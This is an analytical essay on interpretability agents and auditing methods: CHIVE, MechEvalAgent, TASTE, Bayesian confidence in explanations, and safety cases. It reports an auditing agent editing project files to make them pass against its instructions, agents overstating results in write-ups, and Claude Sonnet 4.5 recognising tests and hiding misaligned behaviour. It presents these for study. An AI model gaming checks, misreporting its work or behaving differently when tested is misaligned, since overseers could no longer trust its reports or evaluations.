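Planted behaviours can be harder in other ways. AuditBench trained its models not to confess their quirks, and most natural quirks do not come with such training. An agent may also find a real fault that Llama had before the experiment, which the scoring would count as a wrong guess.

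Some of these differences would raise the success rate and others would lower it, and changing the training method alone cut it from 51 to 22 percent. The rates are therefore useful for comparing tools on the same models, but are poor estimates of how often an agent would find a problem in a released model.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Nobody knows the right explanation of a natural behaviour in advance, but researchers can test what an explanation predicts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that does this for behaviours found mostly in real conversations. It has four steps:

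1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags any unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
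4. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, from 1 to 10. The team kept investigations that scored at least 8.

The judge works separately from the investigator, but both run on Claude Opus 4.6, so they may overlook the same things. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong and do not treat them as correct answers. They use only the measured effects of the edits.

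One investigation concerned a short function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". It multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

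The agent concluded that the names had misled Gemma. The meaning of the names seems to matter, because the mistake also occurred with "upper" and "lower", while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. If any new names made Gemma read the code more carefully, "upper" and "lower" should have suppressed the mistake too.

To build a test from such investigations, the team selected edits that had changed a behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and edits that had changed it by at most 15. With 30 answers before and after an edit, the typical random error in the difference between two rates near 50 percent is

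√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. A change of 50 points is almost four times as large, so it is unlikely to be chance. As a further check, another agent made the edits again from their descriptions, and the team dropped the roughly 10 percent that gave a different result.

A predictor agent then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the results on 1,294 edits for Gemma:

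| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools did not help with a second target model either. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the prompts and settings for each tool.

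The tools did affect individual predictions. In an earlier run, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but nothing specific to the surrounding code. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the explanation and would repeat it without that code.

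In another case, the user had not named a Twitch channel, but Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. The predictor had given the right answer without the tool.

The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor already had both in the conversation. It needed the link between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's output on 479 edits that worked and found an explicit statement of cause in only 3 cases. So much text about other things also seems to have made the predictor less likely to predict that any single edit mattered. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that worked and rose from 74 to 81 percent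 on edits that did not.

### What the CHIVE result leaves open

In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools may still be valuable. Anyone who can run the model can see what an edit does without such a tool. Researchers mostly use these tools for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so.

The behaviours in CHIVE were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. In real audits, researchers can also focus on the few cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising, while CHIVE measured the average case.

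The study excluded steering and patching because changing the model would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict. The three tools it did use all read activations, so they may have missed information the predictor needed in the weights or in the connections between components. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

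These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they are not evidence that the tools work. Many claims in audits also imply a prediction. If a report says a model bypassed a permission check because it thought this was legitimate, readers will assume the model would not have bypassed the check if it had thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" and confirming them with an intervention where possible.

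The team also trained two models on CHIVE's experiments, and both became much better at predicting how edits would change their own answers. But in a separate test, a different model trained on the same data predicted a model's answers as well as that model did, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. When the team trained models to explain their behaviour in open-ended text, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the text often contained confident, specific predictions that were wrong.

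### Running the research again

An agent's report can also be wrong about its own experiments. With AM, critics had to compare the thesis with whatever they could learn about the program, while a research agent usually leaves its code behind. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system called MechEvalAgent that reads the code, runs it and compares the results with the write-up. It makes three kinds of check:

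- **Coherence.** The conclusions should match the results, and the experiments should follow the plan.
- **Reproducibility.** The code should run, and a fresh agent that has not seen the report should get the same results, with numbers within 5 percent.
- **Generalisation.** The finding should hold for at least one example on a new model and one on new data.

The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half by repeating published studies and half by investigating open questions, and people produced the other 10. MechEvalAgent checked each project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed any of the three checks. By this strict standard, 93 percent of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility, 80 percent had at least one with coherence, and 10 percent had at least one with generalisation.

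The last figure is low partly because one working example was enough to pass. The high figures include minor faults, such as code that crashed before the agent corrected it. More worrying, none of the 20 agent projects met the standard for reporting uncertainty, for example with error bars or significance tests, while 6 of the 10 human projects did.

Some write-ups contradicted the results. One agent repeated the study of the Mary and John sentence and reported that its work "strongly supports" the proposed circuit. Its test measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained when only the circuit was working. A good circuit should keep most of that preference, but this one kept −4.2 percent, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.

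Another agent studied how a model recognises questions it cannot answer. Switching off the circuit the agent identified had only 0.73 times as much effect as switching off randomly chosen parts of the model, but the agent still presented the circuit as important. A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples and left out most of the data. The correlation on the full set was higher, at 0.72.

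The human projects had problems too. One paper reported that its method withstood attacks, but the published code did not include the attacks. Another project included a notebook that would not open.

Human experts reviewed the same projects with the same checklist and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. If all 51 are real, the experts found 63 percent of the 138 known problems and MechEvalAgent found 86 percent. But some of the 51 are matters of interpretation. MechEvalAgent often failed projects for repeating blocks of code, which the experts did not consider a fault. The experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but all three were authors of the study, and each project had only one reviewer.

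Running the code made a large difference. The table shows how often each version of the system agreed with the experts:

| What the system could do | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and run everything | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Read everything, run nothing | – | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Read only the report | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

Part of this difference follows from the design, because a system that cannot run code has little basis for concluding that the code works. The two restricted versions did give failing marks to far too many projects. The first column is more surprising, since reading the report alone was almost enough to match the experts on coherence. The experts may have relied mainly on the report there too. In the multilingual project, though, it was an expert who noticed that a figure presented as an average came from a single task.

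MechEvalAgent also needed supervision. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, even though its instructions forbade this. It also altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. The team restricted its file access and tracked every change, which is a sensible precaution with any agent that checks another agent's work.

### Whether a model can judge research

MechEvalAgent did well on questions that running code can settle, but a choice between two research ideas is much harder to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. The researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

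The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. The team estimates that another researcher would choose it 77 percent of the time. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. So general ability does not seem to make a model agree with experts here, though 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

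The human standard is also uncertain, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that both they and the models had too little time.

TASTE covers proposals, which mostly lack the testable claims found in a finished explanation, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model can judge an explanation. Together, TASTE and the MechEvalAgent results suggest asking a model judge specific questions, such as whether the code contains the reported ablation or whether a result contradicts the conclusion. Asking it to rate how convincing or important an explanation is would be much closer to the task on which models did little better than guessing.

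### Correct predictions and attempted fixes

Several agents have reached conclusions that later tests confirmed. In the 2025 auditing game, one agent used interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Outside the games, Anthropic used the agent that holds hundreds of conversations to examine Claude 4 before its release. The agent found behaviours that the company then described in its published assessment, including a tendency for conversations to drift towards spiritual themes.

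In one AuditBench case, a tool seems to have helped the agents. The model expressed scepticism of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. Agents that could only chat found this in 1 of 16 runs, and agents with a sparse autoencoder found it in 8. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 1.5 percent of comparisons, and the benchmark contains 672 comparisons between a tool and plain chat, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

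The agents' logs are better evidence. They show that the autoencoder turned up features about regulation and criticism of government, and that the agents then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Activation oracles did even better on this model, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the tools that only use prompts succeeded in 15.

Natural-language autoencoders have helped people explain natural behaviours, such as an early Claude model sometimes answering English messages in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tool had been necessary in four such cases. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. For every case and both models, the right cause was among the first three explanations in at least 60 percent of attempts.

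Their test may overstate how well the guessers did, because people who already knew the cause wrote the descriptions. It also doesn't show how anyone would choose between the guesses. In the Russian case, the researchers later found the faulty training examples, which is much stronger evidence than either the tool's output or a good guess.

Agents have also worked on fixing problems in models. Anthropic had Claude autonomously train other models to improve their results on public benchmarks of problems such as deception and sycophancy.

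A fix can work even if nobody understands the fault, so a better score on such a benchmark would not show that the agent had explained the problem. For example, training on thousands of honest answers might make a model more honest regardless of why it was deceptive. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers could give it to one group of agents and give another group a plausible but wrong one, then compare how well their fixes work on new tests.

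## How far to rely on one explanation

The record of older programs can help someone judge an agent's explanation only if the two kinds of system are alike in the ways that matter, and they differ in at least three of those ways. Today's agents are far more capable, do not depend on a hand-built notation, and can repeat an intervention on a network exactly and with little effort.

### Objections to the comparison

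AM edited short Lisp definitions and stalled when the definitions grew long. In 2026, a single language model solved or made progress on hundreds of mathematics problems. The failure rates of AM and Graffiti are therefore no guide to how often an agent is wrong, and there is little reason to expect an agent to run out of ideas the way AM did.

Better ideas still need good tests, as A-Lab's disputed compounds showed. Greater capability has also made it harder to see how much of a discovery was already in the system's input, because nobody can go through all of a language model's training data the way critics went through BACON's tables.

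The objection about notation is partly right. BACON.4 could not have stated the sine law from angles alone, but an agent can state it in English or write it as a program. If its instructions force it to give each head one role, a researcher can delete that line in a minute, whereas Lenat had to redesign a whole language to get EURISKO past AM's limits.

But agents still inherit their units of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the obvious parts of a network, such as neurons and attention heads, often do not correspond neatly to functional roles. Researchers also disagree about which unit to use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarises the company Goodfire's case for neurons, which rests partly on the finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised one model's prediction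 error by only 2.9 percent. The post adds that researchers wanted interpretability largely to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A unit that looks tidy on ordinary text therefore still needs testing in those situations.

Interpretability agents differ most from earlier discovery systems in how easily they can test an explanation. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis is still unsettled, while an activation patch takes seconds and anyone with the model's weights can repeat it. An agent can also nearly always write another prompt, whereas the first yeast robot lacked some of the chemicals it needed. There is therefore no good reason to leave an explanation of a network unchecked for years.

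An exact measurement can still be hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, lists self-repair, as seen in GPT-2's backup heads, among the obstacles to fully explaining a network. A commenter with a background in neuroscience, responding to interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, thinks the basic problems of neuroscience would have remained even with easy access to the brain and unlimited experiments, though many people in interpretability seem to assume otherwise. This is one person's judgement, but it fits the CHIVE result that tools for reading activations did not help predictors.

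Agents also have no proof checker like Lean for most of what they report. The closest substitute is a description written as code, but even one that matched the model on every passage tried could fail on the next, just as a long search eventually found a counterexample to Graffiti's conjecture 137. Designers also still choose how explanations are scored. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that interpretability methods use incompatible metrics, and it proposes judging them all on five qualities, including completeness, stability and causal validity. Until something like that is standard, Eureqa's lesson applies in full, and anyone relying on an explanation should find out which others would have passed the same test.

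### One explanation through the checks

Suppose a language model tidies a company's files, and a researcher wants to know why it leaves protected folders alone. A typical prompt is "The folders are Alpha and Beta. Do not delete Alpha. Delete the folder called", which the model completes with "Beta" 90 percent of the time. An interpretability agent studies attention head 14.6 and reports: "This is a protection head. It finds whatever the user has protected and stops the model from choosing it."

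The researcher then goes through the checks in order:

| Check | What the researcher finds | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data and units | All 20 prompts are about two folders. Switching off the head lowers "Beta" only from 0.90 to 0.78. | The claim now covers requests about two folders, and "stops" becomes "makes less likely". |
| Wording | Four drafts ("protects", "guards" and so on) predict the same results. | They count as one hypothesis, and the researcher calls the head K. |
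| Hypothesis language | The agent had to give one role. Of the 100 passages on which K has most effect, 35 contain no instruction, but most of those repeat a name. | There is now a rival: K lowers whichever name occurs twice. |
| Experiments | None of the agent's tests separates the two, because every prompt names the protected folder twice. | The researcher runs a new test, and the agent's description passes. |
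| Score | A second model used the description to predict K's effect on 24 prompts and got 22 right, but half of the prompts were recipes. | Very little, since the rival would have scored about the same. |
| Recall | Asked five times without any evidence, the agent's language model never mentions protected items. | Nothing. There is no sign of recall. |
| Repetition | Four of five new runs agree, and the code contains the reported experiments. | The researcher keeps the description and notes the run that disagreed. |

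The new test uses the prompt "Beta is old and Beta is large. Do not delete Alpha. Delete the folder called", which names the protected folder once and the other folder twice. Switching K off should make "Alpha" more likely if K lowers the probability of the protected name, or "Beta" more likely if K lowers the probability of the repeated name. In this invented case, switching K off raises the probability of "Alpha" from 0.08 to 0.35.

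The resulting description is "On requests to delete one of two folders, K makes the protected folder less likely." It is less interesting than the original but more likely to be true. It does not explain the 35 passages that contain no instructions, and the researcher should say so, so that readers don't assume K has no other function.

### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the tests should raise someone's confidence:

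probability right after a pass = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is the probability, before the test, that the explanation is right, *a* is how often right explanations pass, and *b* is how often wrong ones pass. A reasonable starting value for *p* is 62 percent, because Parkhamchuk and Payne found fault with 38 percent of the one-shot labels they reviewed. This value is rough because those labels described features, and because narrowing the claim about K probably made it more likely to be right by some unknown amount.

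The pass rates are assumptions. Suppose 90 percent of right explanations and 70 percent of wrong ones pass the scoring test with the recipes. Then a pass gives

(0.62 × 0.90) / (0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.70) = 0.558 / 0.824 ≈ 0.68

Suppose the test with the two folder names has pass rates of 85 and 15 percent. Starting again from 62 percent, a pass gives

(0.62 × 0.85) / (0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × 0.15) = 0.527 / 0.584 ≈ 0.90

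A right explanation is slightly more likely to pass the easy test than the hard one. But passing the hard test is much stronger evidence that an explanation is right, because few wrong explanations pass it. An explanation that passes both would have about a 92 percent chance of being right, if the tests make unrelated mistakes.

The second figure assumes one attempt. If an agent had five independent tries and needed only one pass, a wrong explanation would get through 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 percent of the time. A right one would almost always pass, so the result is about 75 percent. (Giving the right explanation only one try, at 85 percent, would make it 71 percent, but that treats the two unequally.)

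It matters even more whether the reader can see the other four results:

| What the reader knows | Right explanations that would do this | Wrong explanations that would do this | Probability right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 62% |
| Passed the easy test | 90% | 70% | 68% |
| Passed the hard test on its only try | 85% | 15% | 90% |
| Passed the hard test at least once in five tries | Almost 100% | 56% | 75% |
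| Passed the hard test once and failed it four times | 0.2% | 39% | Under 1% |

An agent could truthfully write "an intervention confirmed this" in any of the last three cases. The reader needs the full list of tool calls to know which one applies. Five versions of nearly the same prompt are not independent tries, so a real case would usually be less extreme than the last row.

The assumed rates also need testing. If 40 percent of wrong explanations passed the hard test, a single pass would raise the probability that an explanation is right from 62 percent to only 78 percent. A researcher can estimate the rate by giving the same kind of test to descriptions known to be wrong, such as descriptions of other heads.

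### Suggesting experiments and fixing faults

How much confidence is enough depends on what happens if the explanation is wrong. Acting on it makes sense when

*p* > loss if wrong / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

Suppose a right explanation would save a researcher ten hours and a wrong one would waste one hour. An explanation is then worth following up if its chance of being right is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The agent's first report on head 14.6 was good enough to follow up before anyone checked it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view of sparse autoencoders, finding them useful for discovering unexpected things but less useful when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

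Debugging requires more evidence, because a developer who changes the wrong part may break something else. The explanation should come with an intervention that removes the fault, and with tests showing that the rest of the model's behaviour has not changed.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got them all right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They attribute the drop to harm-detecting features, which interact with a refusal feature and reduce certain heads' attention to the correct answer. To test this explanation, they steered against the refusal feature alone, and accuracy rose to 93 percent.

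That recovers about 87 percent of the lost accuracy, which is strong evidence that the feature matters on these questions. The team had also tested other explanations, such as the model coming to believe the wrong answer. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, and two-choice questions are very different from open conversation. A developer trying to understand this one fault would still have enough evidence to act, since they can measure directly whether the fix works.

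### Claims that a model is safe to deploy

No such direct measurement can test a claim that a model is safe, because the claim covers situations that have not happened yet. Companies sometimes support such a claim with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), quoting earlier work, describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established method for deciding how much confidence to place in such an argument.

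K would contribute little to a decision about whether to release a model. If releasing an unsafe model would do a thousand times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, the formula requires a probability of 99.9 percent. Four passes in a row on tests like the one with the folder names would be enough if the tests were independent, but they would probably share a weakness, such as using only English prompts, and the later passes would then add much less evidence. If an argument needed ten separate explanations, each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten were right would be only 35 percent. Even if K were certain, it would cover only one kind of request, and other parts of the model account for most of the model's behavior on those requests.

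A company needs less evidence to act on an explanation that suggests a problem than to rely on a reassuring one. If an explanation suggests that a model ignores protected folders when the instruction is in French, the company can reasonably delay release to check, even if the explanation has a 30 percent chance of being correct.

### What laboratories and evaluators say

The most optimistic statement from the head of a laboratory is in Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding problems such as deception, and he expected such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

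Google DeepMind's team was less hopeful by the end of that year. Disappointed by progress towards fully reverse-engineering networks, it moved to problems where it could measure success. It still sought explanations, but wanted each to make a prediction that could turn out false.

Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* described the main difficulty as proving a negative, since it is unclear how anyone would know that they had not missed the part of the network responsible for deception. One commenter suggested that someone who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only the part they understood. Another answered that no explanation so far accounted for more than 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain. The proposal is sound in principle, but it requires a far more complete explanation than any agent's report provides.

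Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several person-weeks of interpretability work, some of it with semi-automated, agent-based tools. The company thought it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have found coherent harmful goals that were active in many contexts, but did not think it was likely to find problems that appear only in contexts nobody had studied. K has the same limitation on a small scale.

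Anthropic was confident partly because of exercises with models it had deliberately made worse. In one, its automated audit rated all four such versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less aligned than the ordinary versions. The company concluded that its methods catch at least the large majority of the behaviours it studied. However, it had not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection.

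In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explains the choice of the term "risk report" by saying that "safety case" suggests a level of rigour that other industries built up over decades and AI safety does not yet have.

METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. METR answered "Uncertain" on whether the model could hide such goals from the assessment. A main reason was that the model might recognise artificial tests. This verdict covered the whole assessment, of which interpretability was one part. METR added that it would have been less confident overall if the model had not already been in public use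 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that nobody has before a release.

Interpretability can help with the problem METR raised. Google DeepMind's team recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Even a partial understanding of the model was enough to show that the reassuring result was wrong. The DeepMind team also warns that it is hard to verify that such a change comes from the model no longer recognising the test rather than from a side effect of the intervention.

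Similarly, in the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the model's activations suggested it sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The team, which had built the tool that produced these descriptions, then checked the findings with independent methods.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted its main focus away from full understanding. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that safety work increasingly needs interpretability because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team now concentrates on monitoring activations for signs of misbehaviour and on finding the causes of real incidents.

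This is a good argument that people need the tools, but it does not make any particular explanation more reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have largely assumed, rather than tested, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. It also raises the question of whether other methods could do the same safety tasks just as well. A laboratory could test whether the agent's explanations help by giving two groups of auditors the same models, but only one group the explanations, and counting the hidden faults each group finds and the false alarms it raises.
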